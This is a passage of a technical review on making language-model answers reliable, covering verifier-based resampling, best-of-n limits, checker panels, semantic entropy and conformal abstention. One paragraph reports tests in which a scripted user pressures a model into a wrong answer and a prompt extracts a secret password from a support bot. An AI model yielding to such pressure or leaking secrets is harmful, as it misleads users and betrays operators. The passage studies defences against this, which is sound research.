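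On any one question, a later attempt is as likely to be correct as the first, but across a whole test the model soon produces passing answers to the easy questions, so later attempts are mostly at hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with figures based on Llama 3.1 8B. The model succeeds on 87% of attempts at easy tasks, which make up 58% of the test, and on 13% of attempts at hard ones. The verifier accepts all correct programs and a quarter of the wrong ones. The following results are calculated directly from these figures.

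| Attempt | Share of hard tasks among those still open | Right programs accepted (% of all tasks) | Wrong programs accepted (% of all tasks) | Accuracy of accepted programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 55.9 | 11.0 | 84% |
| 2 | 83% | 8.5 | 6.1 | 58% |
| 3 | 97% | 2.8 | 3.9 | 42% |
| 4 | 99.5% | 1.6 | 2.5 | 38% |

If a false positive does as much harm as a correct program does good, the second attempt brings a small net gain and the third brings a net loss. If it does twice as much harm, only the first attempt is worthwhile. If it does more than about five times as much harm, it is better not to use the model.

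The best limit on the number of attempts varied between models. As attempts increased, the share of false positives rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command models. The Code Llama and Command models could therefore make many more attempts when false positives carried a small penalty. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why the share rose faster for some models than for others.

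### Choosing the answer with the highest score

Many verifiers score an answer instead of passing or failing it. The score may come from a reward model, which is trained to predict how good an answer is, or from a language model prompted to rate answers. In *best-of-n* selection, the software draws n answers and returns the one with the highest score.

The highest-scoring of many answers may be unusually good, or the verifier may have overrated it. As n grows, the software has more chances to draw an answer that the verifier badly overrates. Suppose half of a model's answers to a question are right, and these all score 8. Of the wrong answers, 99% score 3 and 1% have some feature that earns them a 10.

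| Answers drawn (n) | Chance that the highest-scoring answer is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 74.5% |
| 10 | 95% |
| 100 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% |

Every answer that this verifier scores 10 is wrong, and with enough draws, one will almost certainly appear. This can happen even though the verifier is excellent by a common measure, scoring a random right answer above a random wrong one 99% of the time.

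Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, derive the limit from the verifier's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. To draw this curve, an evaluator turns the score into a verdict by accepting every answer above a threshold, then plots t against f as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. If the curve starts at the origin with slope m, then for large n

accuracy of best-of-n → pm / (pm + 1 − p).

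This is the same formula as for accepted answers, with m as the ratio t/f at the strictest thresholds. In the example, no right answer scores 10, so m is zero and accuracy falls to zero. If m were 10, accuracy would level off at 91%. Extra draws can reduce accuracy only if the curve is not concave, meaning its slope increases somewhere as the threshold becomes more lenient. In that case, some answers with a higher score are less likely to be right than some with a lower score.

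Accuracy with few samples is a poor guide to this limit, because it depends on the whole curve or its lenient end. With two samples, the flawed verifier in the example gives 74.5% accuracy and a perfect one would give 75%. Dorner and colleagues prove that two verifiers can perform almost identically up to any chosen n, after which one approaches an accuracy of 0 and the other an accuracy of 1. They observed a smaller divergence when Qwen3-1.7B answered school mathematics problems and two larger Qwen3 models scored the answers. The two verifiers gave the same accuracy with few samples but clearly different accuracies with more.

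They also compared best-of-n with resampling until a score exceeds a threshold. Both approach the same limit, but if the curve is concave, resampling is at least as accurate for the same average number of draws, because it can stop after one good answer and draw more when the first answers are poor. Best-of-n is more practical in that the number of draws is fixed and they can all be made at the same time.

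One way to guard against overrated answers is to add up the scores of all samples that give the same final answer, which combines scoring with voting. In the example with 1,000 draws, the right answer would get about 4,000 points, and the wrong answers would get about 1,500 even if they were all the same. *Putting the Value Back in RL* (2025) found that this method beat both plain voting and best-of-n on a mathematics competition with eight or more samples, though only for small models with 1.5 billion parameters. The method can still fail if the model gives the same wrong answer often enough.

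Software can also use a verifier's scores to drop unpromising partial solutions after each step, a method called guided search. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested it on two models with 7 billion parameters, measuring the share of problems for which at least one finished solution was right. In one comparison on school problems, guided search beat plain sampling by more than 20 percentage points when each produced one finished solution, but trailed by about 5 when each produced 32. On harder problems, the deficit reached nearly 30 points. In 77–89% of the failed searches they analysed, the verifier had at some step discarded every partial solution that could still have led to the right answer. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, also warn that seemingly harmless errors in a learned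 verifier can grow into severe failures over many steps.

Evidence from somewhat newer models is mixed. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro check its own answers and found sustained gains from more sampling and checking, enough to outperform o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. But in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026), gpt-oss-20b's accuracy in choosing among its own programs levelled off as it used more compute to choose, regardless of the number of candidates. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, it chose much less accurately than a perfect selector would. These results are compatible because a verifier can keep improving the selection for some time before its errors prevent further gains.

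### Proof checkers

If f is zero, the limit disappears and the formula gives an accuracy of 1 for any p above zero. More attempts then only increase the chance of finding an answer. A model that finds a valid proof once in 1,000 attempts would need 1,000 attempts on average, but the proof it returned would be valid.

In formal languages such as Lean, a small program called a proof checker tests every step of a proof against fixed logical rules, so an invalid proof can't pass unless the checker has a bug. Stroebl and colleagues accept that resampling can scale with this kind of check. A checker that rejects some valid proofs, for example because it runs out of time, does little harm, since the software can keep sampling until another valid proof passes. If the model never produces a valid proof, the software returns nothing, which is usually better than returning a wrong proof.

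Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) prove in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* that a simple method using a verifier can outperform any method that only learns to imitate expert solutions, by a margin that grows with the square root of the computing budget.

However, a proof checker guarantees only that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement matches what its author meant. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a program sorts lists, but the formal statement requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The checker will correctly accept a proof that it does, but this is a false positive if the standard is what the programmer intended.

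Resampling proofs until one passes a check can increase the share of accepted proofs that establish something other than what was intended, because a formal statement that omits a requirement is often easier to prove. Suppose a language model translates requirements into formal statements and 5% of its statements omit something important. If the software finds proofs for all of these but for only half of the faithful statements, 9.5% of the accepted proofs will be for statements that omit something important. More proof attempts cannot correct the statements, so somebody has to check those separately.

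### Repeated checking with regeneration

Most tasks have no proof checker, but an operator can have several fallible checkers judge each answer. *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) describes a version of this called *repeated checking with regeneration*. A language model produces an answer, and n copies of a checking model, running at a temperature above zero, each approve or reject it. If at least k approve, the software returns the answer. Otherwise, it discards the answer and the language model generates a new one.

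If each checker approves a given answer independently with probability a, then

probability that the answer passes = sum over j from k to n of C(n, j) × a^j × (1 − a)^(n − j).

Calculating this for right answers and for wrong answers gives the panel's t and f. The panel can distinguish right answers from wrong ones far better than one checker can, for the same reason that voting improves a system that is usually right.

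Watts and Sokol tested the method on two narrow tasks. In the first, GPT-4o-mini solved a mathematics problem, and a scripted user then insisted on a particular wrong answer. The model then gave a wrong answer in 62 of 100 trials. Individual checkers approved 73% of the right answers and 21% of the wrong ones. With six checkers, 15.6% of 1,000 accepted answers were wrong, at 6.6 times the cost of one unchecked answer. In the second task, a customer-service bot built on GPT-3.5 had to keep a password secret from a user whose prompt was designed to extract it. The bot revealed the password in 11 of 50 trials without checkers and in 3.2% of accepted answers with six.

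The paper gives the threshold as four approvals out of six, but its figures fit a threshold of three. For the mathematics task, the binomial formula predicts a failure rate of 3.7% with four approvals and 15.5% with three, and the paper predicts 15.5%. The second task has the same discrepancy. With a threshold of four, the method may therefore work better than reported, though it would also reject more right answers.

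Watts and Sokol calculate that the failure rate falls exponentially as the operator spends more on checking. By their more cautious estimate, it could reach one in a trillion at 109 times the cost of an unchecked answer on the first task and 160 times on the second. The simpler calculation assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to be approved. The cautious one gives each sampled answer its own approval rate, but still treats the votes on that answer as independent. The failure rate falls exponentially only if at least one right answer has a higher approval rate than every wrong answer.

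A rare but convincing wrong answer would break this condition. Suppose one in 1,000 answers on the mathematics task is wrong, but checkers approve it 99% of the time, more often than they approve any right answer. Right answers make up 38% of all answers, so at least 0.26% of accepted answers will be wrong, whatever n and k the operator chooses. A sample of 100 answers has a 90% chance of containing no such wrong answer, so it cannot support a claimed error rate of one in a trillion. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee the condition when the number of possible answers is enormous, and they recommend that anyone with a high-stakes application run their own tests.

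Different checkers often approve the same wrong answers. Iyengar used stored verdicts by eight language models on answers from Llama 3.1 70B. On the MATH-500 set of competition problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Replacing one judgement with a majority of nine, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised f from 0.507 to 0.534 and t from 0.931 to 0.955. Because f rose proportionally more than t, the extra judgements slightly lowered the maximum accuracy that resampling could reach on these pooled figures. When averaged over individual problems, this maximum hardly changed.

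On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, a majority vote of nine judgements reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and increased that of right ones by 7%. The chance of returning a right answer rose by 1.2 percentage points with four candidates and 4.8 with 64. Weaver, a system that combines the scores of many weak verifiers, instead did worse than a single judgement on GPQA but better than the judges on MATH-500. Choosing the answer it scored highest gave about 43% accuracy on GPQA, compared with 46–49% for a single judgement, and 86–93% on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for the judges.

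No method was best on both sets, so Iyengar recommends measuring the error rates of the model and the verifier on a small labelled sample before choosing how many answers to draw and how often to check them. The best version of this approach came within about 0.8 percentage points of the best possible choice in every setting tested, while each fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one setting. The measurements have to be repeated whenever the model changes, because a new model's wrong answers may pass the same check more often.

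## Withholding answers when samples disagree

If no reliable check is available, a system can decline the questions it seems likely to get wrong and leave them to a person or a stronger model. Repeated runs can help identify these questions, because answers that contradict each other can't all be right.

### Coverage, calibration and discrimination

*Coverage* is the share of questions that a system answers, and the *selective error rate* is the share of those answers that are wrong. The system usually gives each answer a confidence score and withholds answers that score below a threshold.

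Suppose a model answers ten questions, and we measure its confidence in each answer as the share of ten runs that agree with that answer. Seven answers are right, with confidences of 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Three are wrong, with confidences of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4.

| Threshold | Coverage | Wrong answers given | Selective error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100% | 3 | 30% |
| 0.6 | 90% | 2 | 22% |
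| 0.7 | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 1.0 | 30% | 1 | 33% |

Plotting the last column against coverage gives a risk–coverage curve. Raising the threshold to 0.7 halves the error rate, but raising it further increases the error rate because more right answers are withheld while the wrong answer with full confidence is still given.

A confidence score is *calibrated* if it matches the success rate, so that answers with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. In the example, the average confidence is 0.79 but only 70% of the answers are right, so the model is somewhat overconfident. *Discrimination* is the ability of the score to separate right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues,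 2026) describes this as the probability that a random wrong answer looks less certain than a random right one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The example has 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The wrong answer has the lower confidence in 13 of them and ties in three. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is 14.5/21, or 0.69.

A score can have one of these properties without the other. If the model reported a confidence of 0.7 for every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated on these ten questions, but no threshold would reduce its error rate. If it instead halved all its original scores, the AUROC would stay at 0.69 but the calibration would be poor. An operator needs discrimination to decide which questions to decline.

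Even if a system declines only questions it would have answered wrongly, with an error rate of e it must decline at least 1 − (1 − e)/(1 − α) of all questions to reduce the error rate on those it answers to α. With an error rate of 30% and a target of 10%, it must decline about 22% of questions.

### What disagreement proves

Suppose every question has only one right answer, and two independent runs on the same question give incompatible answers with probability d. At least one of any two incompatible answers is wrong. If e is the error rate, the probability that at least one of two runs is wrong is at most 2e. Therefore d ≤ 2e, or

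error rate ≥ d / 2.

If System B gives the same wrong answer every time it fails a given question, two runs disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. Then d = 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and the bound shows that the error rate is at least 0.09, just below the true rate of 0.10. If System A repeats the same wrong answer on each question it fails, d is zero and the bound gives no information, so agreement between runs cannot show that the error rate is low.

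The operator can estimate d without knowing any right answers, as long as answers counted as incompatible cannot both be right. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) gives the counterexample of a request to name a European capital, to which "London" and "Paris" are equally good replies.

Suppose the operator runs each question twice and gives an answer only if the two runs agree. System B answers 82% of the questions, with a selective error rate of 0.01/0.82, or 1.2%. System A answers every question and is still wrong 10% of the time. For System B, a vote among five runs would lower the error rate to 0.9% without declining any questions, but it would take five runs per question instead of two.

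### Comparing programs without an answer key

The bound is especially useful for programs, because software can run two programs on the same input and compare their outputs exactly. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, define "incoherence" as the probability that two generated programs produce different outputs, and prove that it is at most twice the error rate.

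The researchers tested 16 models, including Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 426 short Python tasks from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval. Each model wrote ten programs per task at a temperature of 0.6. The software then generated 1,000 inputs per task by altering sample inputs. For each input, it compared the outputs of two programs drawn at random from the ten. They used the reference programs only to check how well the method worked. The table shows averages over the 16 models.

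| Measure | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 30% | 11% |
| Incoherence | 12% | 6% |
| Lower bound on the error rate (half the incoherence) | 6% | 3% |
| Share of tasks with errors on which programs also disagreed | 69% | 66% |
| Error rate on tasks without disagreement | 19% | 5% |

The lower bound is only about a fifth to a quarter of the actual error rate, so the ten programs must often have made the same mistake. Some of these shared mistakes may be faults in the tests, because task descriptions can be ambiguous and reference programs can be wrong, as Valentin and colleagues acknowledge.

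They also say that the method produces no false alarms. This follows from the proof if each input has exactly one right output. But if a task description does not specify what to do with an empty list, for example, two acceptable programs may disagree.

Valentin and colleagues ranked the models by how many tasks showed disagreement and by errors against the reference programs, and the two rankings were almost the same (rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.94). Evaluators could therefore compare models on new tasks without writing reference programs. But ranking by disagreement would favour a model that makes its mistakes consistently, and a model that produced identical programs every time it attempted a task would get a perfect score even if they were wrong.

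Comparing more programs per task reveals more errors. For GPT-4o on MBPP, disagreement revealed 40% of the tasks with errors when the model wrote two programs, 72% with ten and 81% with 50, while the cost rose from about $2 to $44. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 increased the share of tasks with errors that were detected from 54% to 81%. A higher temperature can introduce new errors that appear in only some of the programs and are easy to detect, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that the method caught more of the original errors.

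### Semantic entropy

With ordinary text, the software has to recognize when differently worded answers mean the same thing. *Semantic entropy* measures how widely the answers to a question are spread over different meanings:

1. Draw K answers to the question at a temperature above zero.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a language model. "The bridge opened in May 1937" implies "The bridge opened in 1937", but not the reverse, so these two would go into different groups.
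3. Calculate the share p_c of answers in each group c.
4. Calculate the entropy, −(sum over all groups of p_c × ln p_c).

If ten answers form groups of seven, two and one, the entropy is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.80. It would be zero if all ten had the same meaning and 2.30 if all ten differed. The operator withholds the answer if the entropy is above a threshold. *HalluScan* (2026) calculates each group's share by counting answers, as here, while *OpenHalDet* (2026) also uses the probability that the model gave to each answer. Some of the later methods listed in *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) replace the groups with degrees of similarity, which would treat the two sentences about the bridge as nearly the same.

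*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Farquhar and colleagues with showing in 2024 that semantic entropy detects some hallucinations (false or unsupported statements by a model), including on unfamiliar questions. It detects the kind they called confabulations, which are arbitrary answers that change from one sample to the next.

The method takes a lot of computation because it needs several answers per question and many comparisons between them. Signals that take less computation include the average log-probability of the tokens in a single answer and the output of a *probe*, a small classifier that makes predictions from the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) compared semantic entropy with a probe trained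 on labelled examples to predict whether the model's answer would be right. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on general-knowledge questions.

| Model | AUROC of semantic entropy | AUROC of correctness probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.82 | 0.75 |

Neither signal was always better, and they were only moderately correlated, so combining them usually beat using either alone. *BEACON* (2026) reports a much lower AUROC of 0.595 for semantic entropy on its own benchmark, against 0.825 for a detector that combines it with 30 other features. The 0.825 comes from the combined detector's best run, so the comparison favours that detector. Semantic entropy's AUROC depends heavily on the questions and models, so an operator should measure it on their own system.

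### Turning a confidence score into an error bound

The scores described so far do not tell the operator which threshold will keep errors below a chosen target. *Conformal* methods find one with the help of labelled examples. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues applied the following procedure to Google's Gemini Pro:

1. Collect n calibration questions with known answers, drawn from the same population as future questions.
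2. Draw several answers to each question, pick the answer that the most other samples match, and use the number of matches as its confidence score.
3. For each possible threshold, count the calibration questions on which the system would give a wrong answer. Call this number E.
4. Choose the lowest threshold for which (E + 1)/(n + 1) is at most α, the target.

On average, the probability that the system gives a wrong answer to the next question is then at most α. Suppose α is 10%, there are 19 calibration questions, and the system draws ten answers to each, so the highest possible score is nine.

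| Score | Questions | Wrong answers | (E + 1)/(n + 1) with the threshold at this score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 | 1 | 2/20 = 0.10 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 2/20 = 0.10 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 3/20 = 0.15 |
| 6 or less | 4 | 3 | 6/20 = 0.30 |

The lowest threshold that meets the target is 8. The system would answer 12 of the 19 questions and decline seven, or 37%.

The added 1 allows for a wrong answer to the new question. With the threshold at 8, the system gives wrong answers to at most two of the 20 questions, counting the new one. The method assumes that the questions are *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new question is then no more likely than any other to be one of those two, so its chance of getting a wrong answer is at most 2/20. The full proof also uses the fact that raising the threshold never adds wrong answers.

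The conformal method needs at least 99 calibration questions to meet a target error rate of 1%, even if the system makes no errors on them. By the rule of three, bounding an error rate at 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300. The conformal method needs fewer because it bounds the error rate only on average.

The guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. In the example, the system answers 63% of questions, so nearly 16% of the answers it gives could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. Guaranteeing a selective error rate is harder because that rate can rise with the threshold, as it did in the ten-question example. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) shows that its guarantee can fail badly for error measures like this.

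Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, examined a simple rule that picks the lowest threshold at which the error rate among answered calibration questions meets the target with a small margin. They constructed a case with 25 calibration questions in which this rule leads to a true error rate of 20.8%, above the 20% target. Their own method starts from a strict threshold that separate labelled data have shown to be safe, then lowers it only as far as the safety margin allows even if every additional answer is wrong.

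The operator can instead calculate an upper confidence bound on the selective error rate at each threshold. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes a method called COIN that does this. The target then holds with a stated confidence instead of on average, but the operator needs more data. In the example with 19 questions, the system answers 12 and gets one wrong, so the upper bound on its error rate is 34% at 95% confidence. To bring the bound below 10%, it would have to answer at least 29 calibration questions without an error.

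### What the guarantee does not cover

The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that the conformal guarantee is an average over both the calibration data and the new question. An operator who happens to draw unusually easy calibration questions will get a threshold that lets too many errors through. The guarantee also does not apply to individual questions, so a system can meet a 10% target and still get some questions wrong every time.

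The same is true of groups of users or questions. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested three small models on school science questions, with a target selective error rate of 10%. When they changed the mix of easy and hard questions after calibration, the error rate exceeded the target in up to 47% of trials. They developed a method that sets a separate threshold for each level of difficulty, which they defined mainly by the model's confidence.

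| Model | Error rate when answering everything | Coverage with one threshold | Coverage with group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 85% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 70% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22.3% | 29% | 8% |

If the confidence scores had separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, the three models would have had to decline only 3%, 8% and 14% of the questions. With one threshold, they declined 15%, about 30% and 71%. The extra refusals result from imperfect confidence scores and from the safety margin, which brought the average selective error rate down to between 5% and 7%.

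Even when the mix did not change, the error rate exceeded the 10% target in 9% to 11% of trials, although the method was supposed to keep that share below 5%. Salem and colleagues blame the small calibration set of about 586 questions. Some of the excess could also come from trying 100 thresholds without correcting for the number of attempts, or from chance variation in the error rate measured on a finite test set.

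Thresholds for known groups do not protect against kinds of questions missing from the calibration data. An operator who keeps receiving feedback can adjust the threshold during use. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) describes a method that does not require the questions to be exchangeable. Its guaranteed error rate exceeds the target by an amount that shrinks as feedback accumulates, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds.

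### How many answers the guarantee costs

Wang and colleagues compared their method with the simple rule on four Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using a target selective error rate of 20%. They computed confidence scores from token probabilities instead of repeated sampling, but conformal methods work with any score.

| Test | Answers withheld by the simple rule | Answers withheld by the stricter method |
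|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science, multiple choice) | less than 1% | 0–7% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge, multiple choice) | 0–5% | 22–39% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge, open answers) | 36–65% | 61–99.6% |

The simple rule has no strict guarantee, but its measured error rate never exceeded the target by more than a quarter of a percentage point in these 12 cases. The stricter method withheld many more answers to rule out any excess. An operator who only needs the error rate to stay close to the target may therefore prefer to use the simple rule and monitor the results.

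No calibration method can fully make up for a weak model. Salem and colleagues report that at a 10% target their models could answer almost no questions on MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options per question. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) derives a minimum share of answers that a system must withhold under any procedure. More accurate models could answer more of the same questions, so these percentages are a poor guide to current leading systems.

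### Answers that are consistently wrong

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time will pass any test based on agreement between its samples. In the experiment by Valentin and colleagues, about a third of the tasks with errors showed no disagreement among ten programs. As described earlier, Tan and colleagues found that such errors did not become rarer as models grew.

Tan and colleagues also measured how well semantic entropy detects each kind of error in four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples. On errors that all 15 samples repeated, it was 0.36 to 0.54, which is close to or worse than chance. The low scores follow largely from how they selected the errors, since 15 answers with the same meaning have an entropy of zero.

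Phillips and colleagues found that when Ministral 8B answered biomedical questions, no entropy threshold brought its error rate below 15% unless the model declined nearly all of them. They also used calibration data to set a threshold for a stricter target error rate, but the error rate on new questions was well above that target. Their rule accepted any threshold that met the target on the calibration questions, without the correction that conformal methods add.

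A conformal guarantee still holds when errors are consistent, because the labelled calibration questions include those errors, but the system answers fewer questions. If System A repeats its wrong answers, its samples agree fully on every question, including the 10% it gets wrong. Agreement then cannot separate right answers from wrong ones, so with a target error rate of 5% and enough calibration questions, the procedure would almost always make System A decline every question.

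Other signals can detect some of these errors. Tan and colleagues trained a probe on the internal activations of the model that gave the answer, and it detected repeated errors with an AUROC of 0.75–0.86. Adding a probe on a second model that read the same answer raised the AUROC to 0.81–0.93. On a different set of questions from the one used in training, the AUROC fell to 0.69–0.79 for the single probe and 0.79–0.88 for the pair. Phillips and colleagues found that adding a correctness probe usually brought error rates closer to their targets, but it did not reliably help semantic entropy on the medical questions, which were the hardest test.

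A second model helps because it often gets different questions wrong. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated the same error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made that error on only 9.6%. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models often choose the same wrong option, but they counted only questions that both models got wrong, so the two results are compatible.

Hamidieh and colleagues used this difference without access to the models' internal activations. They drew two answers from each of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and measured how much the other models' answers differed from the tested model's. They compared this with the disagreement among ten answers from the tested model alone. On HotpotQA, a test whose questions require several facts, accuracy on the most confident 80% of answers rose from 66.2% to 69.2%. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it fell from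 75% to 73%.

Comparing answers across models raised the AUROC for larger commercial models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. It rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The method works best when a question has one right answer that all models express in a similar way. If a question has many acceptable answers, the models will disagree even when they are all right. If the models all make the same mistake, their agreement will make a wrong answer look reliable.

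## Errors that no number of samples removes

An error that remains after voting usually has an identifiable cause. The system may lack a fact or a skill, or the question may be incomplete or ambiguous. Each cause produces a different pattern of answers across repeated runs, but the pattern alone is rarely enough to prove which cause is responsible.

### Four gaps and their repeated runs

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three runs gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. When a model has never learned a fact, further runs tend to produce further guesses. By contrast, a model that learned last year's tax rate may give that outdated rate on every run.

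A model that lacks a skill can make errors even when the prompt contains all the necessary information. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered either 2 or 3 in all ten runs, though the word has only one. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K instead of letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spells the word out and counts correctly.

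Errors from a gap in skill can also look purely random. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, an old type of language model that predicts each word from only the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Since it uses only the words "out of", it gives "her" the same probability in both sentences, and its average error rate across the two is 50% whatever that probability is. If it picks each word half the time, the runs look like coin tosses and voting doesn't help.

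Suppose a customer asks whether a parcel will arrive by Friday, and the assistant can't see the tracking data. It might say yes on 18 of 20 runs because most parcels arrive on time. It would answer the same way if the parcel were lost, so the per-question success probability is 0.9 when the parcel arrives by Friday and 0.1 when it is lost.

When a question has two readings, some runs may correctly answer one and the rest the other. In "How many days are left until 05/06?", the date means 5 June in Britain and 6 May in the United States. If 70% of runs assume the British format, the success probability is 0.7 for a British user and 0.3 for an American one, and a majority vote across runs gives both users the British answer.

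### Zero and nearly zero

Softmax gives every token some probability, so when sampling without truncation, almost every right answer has some chance of being produced. For example, a model that picks a birthday at random is right about once in 365 runs. The chance can be zero if truncation removes a token that every right answer needs, if the length limit is too short for any right answer, or if greedy decoding gives the same wrong answer on every run.

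An operator who has seen only failed runs cannot tell whether the probability of success is tiny or zero, but the difference often doesn't matter in practice. If a model solves a problem once in a billion runs and each run costs one cent, the first success will cost $10 million on average, and the operator will also need a way to recognize that success.

### Facts seen once in training

Kalai and colleagues prove that gaps in knowledge put a floor under the error rate of certain models. The proof concerns *base models*, which have gone through only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to match the distribution of a large body of text. It makes three main assumptions:

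- Each question has one right answer, drawn at random and independently of the others, so no pattern can help the model to work it out.
- The training text contains no errors. It gives either the right answer or "I don't know".
- The model meets questions in the same proportions as in the training text.

The floor depends on the *singleton rate*, s, the share of training examples whose question is answered only once in the whole text. Suppose the text states birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of these statements concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else. The singleton rate is then 20%. By a method that goes back to Alan Turing, this share also estimates the probability that the next statement will concern somebody who has not appeared at all. The model has no information about that person's birthday. The theorem says that, with a probability of at least 99%,

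error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays m is 364, so with N at 100 million and δ at zero, the error rate is at least 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18%. With only 300,000 examples, the third term would exceed 20% and the theorem would say nothing.

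Kalai and colleagues turn the model into a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that the model's error rate must be at least about twice the classifier's. When no pattern separates right birthdays from wrong ones, the classifier makes many errors on people absent from the training data, so the model must too.

The term δ is the difference between how often the model's own outputs exceed that probability and how often the training text does. A model that replies "I don't know" about every unfamiliar person makes no errors, but its δ is large because the training text does give dates for such people. Ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero. Errors are therefore inevitable for a well-calibrated base model, but not for every system. A program that answers only from a database and a calculator, and declines every other question,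 would never be wrong. A model that always names a date, however, will be right about an unfamiliar person only once in 365 times.

The assumptions fit birthdays better than most other facts, which can often be partly inferred, as nationality can from a surname. Users may also ask about obscure people more or less often than the training text mentions them, which would change the floor on the error rate. Kalai and colleagues concede that it is unrealistic to assume users' questions have the same mix as the training text, and argue that errors in real training text would push the error rate higher.

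Retrieval adds search results to the prompt, so the model can read a fact instead of recalling it. It doesn't help with counting letters, and the model may still guess if the search finds nothing. Kalai and colleagues attribute some of this guessing to scoring, since nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for declining to answer. They propose telling the model in each question to answer only if its confidence exceeds t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points and a right answer earns one, so guessing raises the expected score only above 90% confidence.

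### A proposed ceiling set by context

Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proposes a general limit for gaps in the input. Let H(Y) be the entropy of the target output, which measures how uncertain it is before anyone reads the prompt, and let H(Y|X) be the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The working paper defines

reliability ceiling = (H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(Y).

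The argument is that a model sees only the prompt, and processing can lose information but not create it. Majumdar divides the remaining gap into two parts. More context, such as a missing customer record, could close the first part. The second part is subjective, such as differences in literary taste, and nothing could close it.

The ceiling is a share of information and can be far from the highest possible accuracy. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely before the prompt is read, and the prompt makes one of them 90% likely. The best possible accuracy is then 90%, but the ceiling is 0.53. If instead "yes" is right 90% of the time and the prompt adds no information, the ceiling is zero, but always answering "yes" is still 90% accurate.

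The claim that the model has no access to missing context is also doubtful for factual questions. Majumdar counts missing world knowledge as part of that context, but a trained model's weights contain much of this knowledge. The argument works better for facts that no training could supply, such as the delivery status of one customer's parcel. Subjective tasks raise another problem, because a poem can satisfy its reader without matching a particular target text.

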